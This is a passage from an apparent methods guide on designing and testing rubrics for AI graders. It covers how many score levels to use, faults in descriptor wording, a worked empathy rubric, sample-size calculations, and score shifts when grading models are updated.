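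The best number of examples varies by task. In the interview study, a fourth or fifth example made results worse because the grader's scores drifted toward the last example's score. But *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that ten examples worked better than fewer for biology answers that either meet a criterion or don't. A developer can try a few different numbers and orders of examples. Taking the examples from the same task also helps, as an earlier study cited in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) recommends for judging search results.

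The scores on the examples have to come from a trustworthy source. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method in which the grading model scores the example that later appears in its prompt. This might make the model's scores steadier, but it can't correct a lenient model, because the example's score would be lenient too. In frame-of-reference training, experts agree on the scores before the trainees arrive.

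The test must not include any response that appears in the prompt, since the grader has already seen its score. Rao and Callison-Burch set aside 20 of their 100 conversations for this purpose. Revising a rubric requires another split, because the rubric can overfit the responses used to improve it. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) uses the same three sets as Harada and colleagues: one for finding errors, one for choosing between revisions and one for the final test.

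The second set can't also serve as the third. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good rubrics, and chance moves each one's measured QWK up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the results are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will look nearly 0.08 better than it is. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the rubrics are tested on the same responses, so chance affects their results in partly the same way. But a gain of 0.05 on the set used for choosing may still be due entirely to chance.

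If the bank had 200 calls with expert scores, it might use five as examples, 60 to find errors, 60 to choose between rubrics and 75 for the final test. It should keep each worker's calls in one set, so that fitting the rubric to particular workers' habits can't improve its test results. If the bank revises the rubric again after a disappointing final result, it will need newly scored calls for the next test.

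## Writing level descriptors for an AI grader

Anyone writing a rubric for an AI grader has to decide how many levels to use, which ones to describe and how specific to make the descriptions. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices. For the rest, the best guide is what other teams did and where their rubrics failed.

### How many levels

Extra levels let a grader record smaller differences, but only if it can tell neighboring levels apart. Landy and Farr found no gain in human raters' reliability beyond five levels.

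For some qualities, even five levels are too many. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center wrote its own rubrics to test Salamandra, a family of language models for European languages. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team tried to divide certain criteria into five levels but found the steps so fine that even human experts would struggle to score accurately, so it made those criteria yes/no. Four of the 12 criteria are yes/no, covering whether a math answer is correct, whether an answer is relevant, whether a paraphrase is complete, and whether it is grammatical and in the right language. The other eight have five levels.

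A two-level scale suits the math answers but works less well for scoring the completeness of a paraphrase, because a paraphrase that drops one adjective gets the same 0 as one that drops half the sentence.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* compares scales with three, five and seven points. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it estimates how able each student is and how each question behaves at the same time. In this study, chatbot replies take the place of the students. The questions are slightly altered copies of one grading prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. For each copy, the chance that a reply of quality θ scores at least *k* is:

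P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

Here β*ₖ* is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring *k* or higher, and α measures how sharply the grader separates better replies from worse ones. The study then calculates reliability, the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The table shows the average reliability across seven AI graders.

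| Points on the scale | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Five points did clearly better than three. Seven did slightly better than five on two dimensions and worse on the third.

The gain in reliability from three to five levels may be exaggerated. The printed prompt for the three-point scale gives the range for naturalness as 1 to 5 in one line and 1 to 3 in another, which could have confused the graders. Reliability here also means that a grader is consistent across near-copies of one prompt, not that its scores are closer to human ones. Five levels is still a sensible place to start, and these results give developers no reason to write seven.

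### The numbers on the scale

The choice of numerical scale can change the scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. Of the scores on the other 12 scales, 14.2% differed from the 0–5 scale's scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on the 0–10 scale. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

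On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer. Grading empathy or clarity calls for judgment.

The largest shifts came from unusual score ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave 78.9% of them the maximum. It apparently didn't adjust its usual top scores to the 7.2 maximum.

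Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the grader to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On math problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognize in a conversation than in a math solution.

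The experiments did not test rubrics with level descriptors or a 1–5 scale, so the effect on a typical rubric may be smaller. A developer should still choose one set of numbers and keep it. If a team switches from 0–5 to 0–100 midyear, it won't know how much of the change in its average score came from its model rather than the new scale.

### Which levels to describe

Salamandra's rubrics describe every score, even though the team knew of research suggesting that AI graders may agree better with people when the rubric doesn't describe each level. The team wanted to know what each score meant, instead of relying on how the grader interprets a 3.

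Level descriptions are more useful for diagnosing a model's problems than for deciding which of two models is better. If the average clarity score drops from 4 to 3, a developer can read the descriptions of those two levels and see what has probably gone wrong.

Describing every level also requires finding a real difference between each pair of adjacent levels. The middle levels are usually the hardest to describe, just as good middle anchors are scarce on a BARS. The surgical-feedback rubric by Kocielnik and colleagues avoids some of this work by describing only levels 1, 3 and 5.

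If a rubric leaves some scores undescribed, its author should explain how to use them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined a 100-point Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria. Three university students of Korean language and literature had used it to score 30 essays, six by school pupils and 24 by language models. Many criteria list the scores 5, 3 and 1. Two criteria about evidence describe only a 5 and a 1, and creative content is scored either 0 or 10.

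In 47 of 1,440 cases, the readers chose scores that weren't on the list, and the rubric has no rule for interpreting them. One reader apparently gave a 1 for creative expression, where the choices were 0, 5 and 10. It is impossible to know whether the 1 meant a faint trace of creativity or was a mistake.

The 47 scores that fell between listed values had little effect on the results. When Park and Han moved them all to the next listed value up or down, no group's average total changed by more than 1.56 points. But adding a sentence such as "Use 4 for work that falls between the descriptions of 3 and 5" or "Use only the scores listed" to the rubric could have prevented the problem.

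Another option is to put the detail into the definition of the dimension. The item-response-theory study expanded one-line definitions into short paragraphs, some of which explain what lower and higher scores indicate. Scores then usually varied less when the prompt changed slightly. For naturalness, the measure of this variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout. Average reliability for naturalness barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80. Longer definitions seem to do more to reduce the effect of small wording changes than to help a grader tell good replies from bad ones.

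### General or task-specific wording

A general descriptor, such as "answers the question accurately", works for many tasks, so its author can check it once and reuse it. A score of 4 then has the same description on every task. A task-specific descriptor can name what a good answer to a particular question contains, which leaves the grader less to interpret.

Salamandra's team wrote separate criteria for each kind of task, such as translation and summarization. Zhang and colleagues wrote a five-level rubric for each of 18 open-ended questions in their benchmark of simulated people, and BiGGen-Bench does the same for each of its 765 items. But with a separate rubric for each question, a 4 may be harder to earn on one question than on another, so a difference in scores between two questions may only reflect how strict their rubrics are.

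General wording has the opposite problem, as the Korean rubric shows. Readers applied the same descriptions to essays from elementary, middle and high school. The average total score rose from 42.50 in elementary school to 53.83 in middle school and 64.00 in high school, although each average covers only two essays. A shared scale can show this rise, but not whether an elementary pupil writes well for their age.

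Task-specific wording also has to fit every version of the task. Salamandra's team phrased each summarization request in three ways. In the English example, only one version asks for a single sentence, and the other two ask for a summary without specifying a length. Yet the top level for informativeness requires "a single, concise sentence", and the bottom level for conciseness mentions breaking a one-sentence requirement. A model that answered "Summarize this text please" with three good sentences could lose points for exceeding a limit that wasn't in its prompt. Reading the rubric next to all three prompts would have revealed the mismatch.

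A rubric that covers many tasks can keep general levels and add a line for each task. For a summary task, the line might list the three facts that the summary must include.

### Abstract statements, observable behavior and examples

A rubric author can describe a score of 4 for empathy as an abstract quality ("shows strong empathy"), as an observable behavior ("names the user's feeling") or through a sample reply. Observable behavior is usually best because it gives the grader something to look for and, unlike a sample reply, isn't tied to one situation.

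Zhang and colleagues take this approach in their rubric for assertiveness. At level 2 the person "only hints indirectly" and gives up after slight pushback. At level 4 they give reasons for their view and press it again when somebody objects. A grader can check whether the person did each of these things.

Each rubric also lists signs that point to a high or low score, for use in borderline cases. The prompt tells the grader to quote three to five passages as evidence and to ignore length and vivid writing. These precautions are sensible, but the study doesn't compare the rubrics with simpler versions, so it is unclear how much any of them helps.

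The most concrete descriptors use counts. The Korean rubric gives full marks for spelling and standard usage if errors amount to less than 1% of the words. This leaves little room for disagreement, but all 72 ratings of the language models' essays reached the maximum, so the criterion couldn't distinguish between the models.

At the other extreme, the same rubric scores natural Korean phrasing as either 5 ("appropriate") or 0 ("inappropriate"). One reader gave all six of GPT-4o's essays a 0, and another gave all six a 5. The readers disagreed even with only two levels to choose from, because the rubric doesn't define "appropriate" phrasing.

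The essay and coursework studies support using sample replies alongside such descriptors, not in place of them.

### Faults in the wording

Published rubrics contain several faults that an author can find without running a grader.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Levels differ mainly by words of degree | Salamandra's levels for translation accuracy run from "mostly inaccurate" through "somewhat accurate" to "mostly accurate" | Two graders can find the same errors and choose different levels |
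| A new quality appears partway up | Salamandra's rubric for informativeness mentions concision only at level 5 | A complete but wordy summary can't get a 5, and it loses points again under conciseness |
| Two levels share a condition | The same rubric allows "minor inaccuracies" at both 3 and 4 | Minor inaccuracies don't help the grader choose between them |
| One level includes another | In the Korean rubric, "at least one" inappropriate piece of evidence earns a 3, and "two or more" earn a 1 | An essay with two such pieces fits both levels |

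Describing a text's effect on a reader works better than separating levels with words like "somewhat" and "very", though those words make five levels easy to write. In Salamandra's rubric for translation fluency, the text is incomprehensible at 1, takes effort to understand at 2, is understandable but unnatural at 3, and could pass for a native speaker's at 5. These levels still need judgment, but a grader can more easily decide whether it had to reread a sentence than whether the sentence is "somewhat" fluent.

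To find such faults, the author can write down what a response must do to move up from each level to the next. If the author can only write "more" or "better", the two levels differ only in degree. If the first step depends on accuracy and the next on length, the scale is probably measuring two things.

### A draft for empathy

Suppose a developer wants to grade how well a chatbot "responds with empathy to a distressed user". This is a plausible first draft:

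| Score | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Names the user's feeling, connects it to what they described, and asks what would help |
| 4 | Names the user's feeling |
| 3 | Offers general sympathy without naming the feeling |
| 2 | Gives advice that the user did not ask for |
| 1 | Ignores or dismisses the user's distress |

Every line describes something observable, and none relies on "somewhat" or "very". But a user might write that their dog died on Tuesday, that they can't concentrate at work, and that they just needed to tell someone. The chatbot might answer, "You must be heartbroken. Try to get more exercise, and think about adopting another dog in the spring."

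The first sentence earns a 4 and the second earns a 2. A grader might average the two scores and give a 3, but the description for a 3 is the only one that is clearly false, since the reply does name the feeling. Anyone who later looked up what a 3 meant would misunderstand what the chatbot had done.

The usual instructions don't settle the matter either. Under BiGGen-Bench's prompt and the one by Zhang and colleagues, the grader must choose the description that matches best, but here two match equally well. Zhang and colleagues also require a score of 1 or 2 for an answer that matches only the low levels, but this reply also matches a high one. Their instruction to look for evidence against a high score before giving one would count against a 4, but it doesn't determine how much lower the score should be.

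The scale is at fault because its levels don't all describe the same behavior. Levels 1, 3 and 4 are about recognizing the feeling, and level 2 is about holding back advice. Level 5 covers recognition but also requires a question about what would help, which no other level mentions. A grader therefore has no level for a reply that connects the feeling to the user's situation but doesn't ask a question.

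### Three ways to repair it

The first repair is to split the dimension. One scale now covers only how well the reply acknowledges the feeling:

| Score | Acknowledges the user's feeling |
|---|---|
| 5 | Names the feeling and connects it to what the user described |
| 4 | Names the feeling without connecting it to the user's situation |
| 3 | Offers general sympathy, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" |
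| 2 | Mentions what happened but offers no sympathy |
| 1 | Ignores or dismisses the distress |

A separate yes/no question asks whether the reply gives advice the user did not ask for. The chatbot's reply gets a 4 on the scale and a "yes" on the question. The developer can see that the chatbot recognizes feelings but gives advice too quickly, which a single score would have hidden.

If the developer needs one number, they have to decide how much to deduct for unrequested advice. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) face the same issue in *PersonalPlan*, with a system that plans programming lessons. Their score for teaching quality combines whether a plan covers prerequisites first, avoids giving away the answer, includes the main phases of teaching and suits the learner. AI graders and fixed rules share the checking. The separate results are worth keeping with a combined score like this, because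 two plans can get the same total for different reasons.

The second repair keeps the original five levels and adds a precedence rule: "If the reply gives advice that the user did not ask for, score it no higher than 2." The chatbot's reply now gets a 2. The rule takes one line and produces a single score, but it caps a kind reply with one suggestion at the same score as a cold list of tips.

The rule also needs an exception. If a user mentions suicide, a good reply may include a crisis line even if they didn't ask for one, and the rule as written would lower its score. The developer could add, "Information about urgent help does not count as advice."

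An author should base the limit of 2 on human ratings rather than instinct. A few people could score several replies that combine warmth with unrequested advice. If they mostly give 3s, the limit is too harsh, and the author should rewrite the description of level 3 to include such replies. The similar rule in *SPLICE* also came from human ratings.

The third repair is to keep the descriptions of 5 and 1, delete the other three, and tell the grader to use 2, 3 and 4 for replies in between. The grader can then give the chatbot's reply a 3 without contradicting any description. The rubric is also quicker to write, and the next section covers an experiment on how well such rubrics work. But one grader could give the reply a 4 for its warmth and another could give it a 2 for the advice, and the rubric wouldn't show which was right. Salamandra's team also wanted its descriptions to explain what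 each score meant, and this rubric no longer does that for 2, 3 and 4.

Splitting is usually the best choice when the developer wants to improve the chatbot, because the scores show what to fix. A precedence rule makes sense when one fault, such as mocking the user, should outweigh everything else. Describing only the ends of the scale suits a quick comparison between models, or a quality whose middle levels nobody can describe.

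The developer should test the repaired rubric on other kinds of replies. Suppose the user had ended the message with "What should I do?" and the chatbot had described their grief perfectly but suggested nothing. The split rubric would give this reply the best possible result, a 5 for acknowledging the feeling and a "no" for unrequested advice, even though the reply ignored the question. The rubric also needs a yes/no question about whether the reply gives the help the user asked for.

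## Testing whether level descriptors improve an AI grader

To test whether describing every score level helps an AI grader, a developer can have it score the same responses with and without the descriptions. In several versions of this test, telling graders which quality to judge improved their scoring, and describing every level usually added a smaller improvement.

### Four versions of the prompt

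The repaired empathy rubric has five levels for how well a chatbot acknowledges a user's feeling. To test it, the developer writes four prompts:

| Prompt | What it tells the grader about scoring |
|---|---|
| No rubric | Rate the quality of this reply from 1 to 5 |
| Dimension only | Rate how well this reply acknowledges the user's feeling, from 1 to 5 |
| Ends described | The same, with descriptions of 1 and 5, and an instruction to use 2, 3 and 4 for replies in between |
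| All levels described | The same, with all five descriptions |

If the rubric also defines the dimension, the developer should add a prompt that has the definition but no levels. Otherwise a gain from the definition will look like a gain from the levels.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the number of runs, the grading procedure, and any reference answer or scored examples. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) left the rubrics unchanged but had a model pick out the relevant evidence in each student's answer before scoring it, and agreement with human scores rose. A developer who added such a step to only one prompt would mistake its effect for that of the descriptors.

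A rubric's layout can also affect how much AI graders agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, splitting the rubric for news summaries into a list of smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among five AI graders, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556.

At least two people should score each response using the complete rubric, without seeing the AI grader's scores. The developer should not use these responses in any work on the rubric.

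### How many responses the test needs

The result to report is the difference in agreement with human scores between two prompts, with a confidence interval. A method called the bootstrap gives one:

1. From the *n* scored responses, draw *n* at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate each prompt's agreement with the human scores on that sample, and subtract one from the other.
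3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Both prompts were used to grade the same responses, so an unusually hard sample affects both results, and its effect partly cancels out when the two are compared. Responses that answer the same question or summarize the same article are not independent, so the developer should draw them as a group.

Small tests have wide intervals. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in computational science, compares an AI grader with human raters on 40 cases for one of its yes/no measures. The kappa is 0.17, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.33.

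A difference between two prompts is somewhat easier to measure. If each prompt's scores have a correlation of *r* with the human scores and of *s* with each other, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

√(2*v*/*n*), where *v* = (1 − *r*²)² − *s*(1 − 2*r*²) + ½*r*²(1 − 2*r*² − *s*²)

Suppose *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.85, so *v* is about 0.09. With 40 responses, the 95% interval then extends about 0.13 either side of the measured difference. This falls to about 0.08 with 100 responses, 0.05 with 300 and 0.03 with 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.05, the developer needs nearly 600 responses. Most of the expense is in the human scores, because AI grading is cheap. The 129,770 grading requests for the experiments in *Agreement Without Alignment* cost about $237.

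The developer should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify keeping the descriptors. Without that threshold, the developer could easily treat "no significant difference" as proof that the descriptors do nothing, when the test may have been too small to detect an improvement of that size.

The developer should also report how far the grader's average is from the human average, because a correlation ignores constant errors.

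### Removing parts of the BiGGen-Bench prompt

Yamauchi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on BiGGen-Bench by removing the evaluation criteria, the reference answer, or both from the prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each response five times, and the researchers correlated the average with human scores. They also measured self-consistency across the five runs with Krippendorff's alpha.

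| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with humans | GPT-4o, self-consistency | Llama 3.1, correlation with humans | Llama 3.1, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria hurt the grader's performance more than removing the reference answer, and removing both hurt it more than the two separate losses combined. For GPT-4o, the loss was 0.075 without the criteria and 0.028 without the reference answer, which add up to 0.103, but 0.179 without both. Each part seems to make up for some of what the grader loses when the other is missing, so a developer who tests descriptors with a reference answer in the prompt will probably find a smaller benefit than one who tests them without it.

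The "no criteria" prompt omits both the dimension's name and the five score descriptions, so its lower correlation can't show how much the descriptions alone contributed.

Agreement with humans fell, but self-consistency barely changed. Without criteria or a reference answer, GPT-4o still had an alpha of 0.896 across repeated runs, so a developer who checked only self-consistency would have seen little sign of the drop in agreement.

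Some of that consistency came from having the grader write feedback before its score. When GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the criteria lowered its alpha from 0.912 to 0.818. With the complete prompt, writing feedback first barely changed agreement with humans (0.666 with feedback and 0.664 without).

### Describing only the ends of the scale

Yamauchi and colleagues then kept the dimension in the prompt and removed only some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, in terms of correlation with human scores and self-consistency.

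The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that describing only the highest and lowest scores "yields the most reliable results", but the results section reports "little difference" between the two prompts. The prompt that described only the highest and lowest scores had the highest correlation, but the paper gives no confidence interval for its lead. The result supports leaving out middle descriptions that are hard to write, but it is weak evidence for deleting good ones.

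The correlation is also a weak test of whether descriptions of the middle levels lead to the right scores, since it might hardly change if a grader gave a 4 to every response that deserved a 3.

Some rubrics describe only part of the scale. Wen and colleagues describe levels 5, 3 and 1 and have the grader interpolate 2 and 4. They calibrated these descriptions against human annotations but did not compare them with a version that described every level.

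### Averaging repeated scores

Yamauchi and colleagues also tested ways of combining the five scores. With the complete prompt, GPT-4o's average correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most common score and 0.635 for a single score generated without randomness. For Llama 3.1, the average scored 0.641 and the single score 0.593. When the grader's scores are split between 4 and 5, the average can fall between them, while the other methods usually give a 4 or a 5.

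Llama's gain of 0.048 is more than half of what it lost without the criteria. A developer who averaged five runs for one prompt but used one run for another would badly distort the comparison.

Other studies found less benefit from averaging. Sunkavalli found that averaging a model's scores over several runs made essay scores steadier but not more accurate. Each score was the total of five sub-scores, so it could already take many values, and the fractions produced by averaging added less. Random variation between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences in the models' overall harshness accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for 14.3%. Averaging one model's runs can't reduce either of these differences between models.

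Averaging is worth trying on a 5-point scale if the extra cost is acceptable. It won't fix a grader that is too harsh.

### Long rubrics and short ones

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested how much text a rubric needs. Four models scored 12,100 essays by English learners, using the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version, or only an instruction to rate the response from 0 to 5.

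Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with experts more when given the full rubric than the short one. The difference was statistically significant but less than 0.01 in QWK. With 12,100 essays, even a difference too small to have practical value can be significant. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two rubrics. All three models did better with either rubric than with none.

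Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher scores and moved away from the experts.

Yoshida's short rubric describes every level from 0 to 5, in an average of 13 words each. The experiment shows that three of the models needed few words per level. It doesn't show whether they needed all the levels described, or any of them, because no prompt described only some levels or named a dimension without levels.

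The experts' scores were also too coarse to test some of the distinctions in the rubric. They had only three values (low, medium and high), so Yoshida converted every model score above 3 to high and every one below 3 to low. A description that helped a model tell a 4 from a 5 couldn't have improved its result.

A shorter rubric saves money because providers charge by the token, a unit of text. Claude's average prompt was 1,077 tokens with the full rubric and 665 with the short one. But the saving isn't worth much if the shorter rubric leaves out a distinction that the developer needs. Huynh and colleagues, for example, got lower agreement on both of their essay tasks with a generic rubric than with a detailed one.

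### Naming the dimension or describing its levels

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to the four-prompt test. It compared three prompts on eight datasets that include human scores. The first prompt asked for a quality rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third also defined the criterion and described the scores. None of the prompts included a reference answer. The second prompt, which only names the criterion, amounts to a plain scale.

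The table gives average correlations with human scores.

| Grader | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.037 on average across the six models, and the full rubric added another 0.017. The strongest model gained almost nothing from the full rubric, while the two weakest open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained the most. Phi-3 got worse. These figures have no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

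The effect of full rubrics varied widely between criteria. They helped most with "engagement" criteria, such as whether a story is surprising or shows empathy. On one set of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with only the criterion named to 0.340 with the full rubric. For fluency, the correlation hardly changed, probably because models have already learned what fluent writing is. For "insightfulness", it fell from 0.444 to 0.339.

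A chatbot developer therefore has more reason to describe levels of empathy than levels of grammar. But the full rubric added a definition and the level descriptions together, so even the gains on stories may be partly due to the definition.

### Tests with newer models

The graders in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards, and stronger models might need less explanation. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 as graders of answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model graded at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, making six graders. For 12 questions, Lin removed the criteria and levels, then the official answer too.

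| What the graders had | Agreement among graders (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

When the prompt included the official answer, adding level descriptors made no measurable difference to agreement. When the prompt had neither the official answer nor the level descriptors, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third of its size.

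This seems to contradict Yamauchi and colleagues, who found that criteria mattered more than a reference answer. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. An official answer provides most of what a grader needs to score a chemistry question, but a reference answer to an open-ended request is only one of many good responses. Three of Lin's 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and on essays the graders barely distinguished between the writers, whatever guidance they had.

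Lin also had no human scores. The graders agreed with one another without level descriptions, but they may have shared mistakes that a human examiner would have caught.

*Agreement Without Alignment* compares newer graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with human scores. A model rewrote each rubric once, under instructions not to add requirements. The rewrites changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. Better wording may do little to improve current models' grading if the rubric's content stays the same.

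Descriptions made a much larger difference in *When Rubrics Change* (2026), on essays scored for critical thinking. Adding them raised accuracy from 0.226 to 0.362 and alpha from 0.019, hardly better than chance, to 0.318. Without descriptions, a model may be poor at inferring what separates the levels of a critical-thinking scale, whereas most people would roughly agree on what a 1 for fluency looks like.

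None of these 2026 experiments compares describing the ends with describing every level. For that comparison, the evidence is still GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

### How this compares with human raters

The main results for AI graders resemble those from older comparisons of anchored and plain scales. Burnaska and Hollmann's students gained more from well-chosen dimensions than from anchors, and most of the models Murugadoss and colleagues tested gained more from the name of a criterion than from its full rubric. For both human raters and AI graders, the benefit also depends on the task. No rating format was best for both jobs in Borman's 1979 experiment, and full rubrics helped AI graders much more with stories than with news summaries.

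AI graders lack the fading memory and the motives that psychologists blamed when anchors did little for human raters, yet many AI graders still gained little from detailed levels. Perhaps both gained little because they already share a rough idea of good and bad work, at least for familiar qualities. This is only a guess, since models and people could ignore the same descriptions for different reasons.

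Some of the AI findings have no close counterpart in the human research. For example, appraisal forms don't come with a reference answer, so nobody could test whether a reference answer would make anchors redundant.

Models also vary a lot in how they respond to the same rubric change. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, adding context and examples improved GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on word choice but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.507. Human raters may differ this much too, but a developer can pick the model that works best with the rubric, while an employer can't have one supervisor rate everybody.

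### Severity changes when the model changes

A developer who has tested a rubric may still get different scores after a model update. Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay graders, registered before data collection, measured severity, which is how much lower or higher a grader scores than a reference. It included five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. The table shows the results for the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. A positive change means the newer model gave higher scores.

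| Older and newer model | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. If a school switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before.

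Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI graders do. On four sets of English essays, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the most lenient and most severe AI graders were 15% to 33% apart. Comparing 11 models with two people exaggerates the difference, but Sunkavalli's fairer comparison of standard deviations still found 8 to 15 times as much variation among the models.

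The rubric's wording can also affect how severely a model grades. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the models' order from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric but changed considerably for the English one. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, treats a grader and its rubric as a single measuring instrument because a new rubric changes what the same model measures.

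Correcting a model's average offset takes few human-scored responses. The typical error after correction was 167 points with 10 essays, only slightly higher than the 160 points with 100. But subtracting one number from every score can't correct an offset that varies with essay quality. Relative to the human raters, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones on two of the English tasks, and more generous to strong essays on another.

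Sunkavalli didn't test whether more detailed level descriptions would reduce the gaps between models. A developer could test this by running two model versions on all four prompts. If the descriptors anchor the scale, the two versions' average scores should be closer when the prompt describes every level.

### When to test again

Detecting a shift takes less work than the original test. The developer scores a fixed set of responses with the old and new versions and checks whether the average difference in scores is distinguishable from zero. The developer needs human scores only to decide which version is more accurate.

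In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ, when the differences between versions have a standard deviation of σ, the required number is roughly:

*n* = (2.8σ/δ)²

If σ is 0.6 points for the empathy grader and the developer wants to detect a shift of 0.25 points, the formula gives about 45 responses.

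A developer needs to save the old model's scores before the model changes, because it may not be available afterward. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider restricted access to older models. Providers can also replace a model while keeping its name, so a developer should rescore the fixed set on a schedule even when nothing seems to have changed.

| What changed | What to run |
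|---|---|
| Nothing known | The fixed set, on a schedule |
| Model version or provider | The fixed set with the old and new versions, then a new offset if the average has moved |
| Wording of the rubric | The held-out test against human scores |
| Language, type of task or kind of writer | The held-out test, with newly scored responses from the new setting |

The four-prompt comparison is worth repeating when the developer moves to a different model family. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3 did worse with more detailed rubrics, so a rubric that helps one model may hurt its replacement.

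## How anchors mislead human and AI graders

An anchor can make a rating less accurate when it matches something atypical that the person did. Suppose the top anchor on the bank's rapport scale describes a worker who offered to ring a bereaved caller back another day. A supervisor is rating someone who did almost exactly that in March but was curt with callers for the rest of the year. The year as a whole deserves a 2, but the supervisor reads the anchor, remembers the call in March and gives a 5.

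Retranslation doesn't prevent this. Even if the judges placed the act correctly on the scale, they can't know whether it will be typical of the workers who are rated later.

### One act that matches the scale

Murphy and Constans tested this in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987). They had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on anchored scales. The anchors described good or bad things that the lecturer did on the tape but that didn't represent the lecturer's performance as a whole. Half of the raters read the scale before watching and half afterward.

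Ratings moved toward the anchors, and it made no significant difference whether people read them before or after the lecture. If the anchors had worked by drawing attention to matching behavior during the lecture, they should have had more effect on people who read them beforehand. Murphy and Constans concluded that anchors may distort what raters recall but probably don't distort what they observe.

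The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence about its cause. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of scale and reading order had 45 people. The standard error of the difference in bias between the two reading orders would then be twice that of the average bias, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on observation.

The explanation could also be faulty reasoning rather than faulty recall. A rater might remember the whole lecture accurately and still reason that a lecturer who did what is printed beside the 6 must be a 6. The rater would make the same mistake whether they read the scale before or after the lecture.

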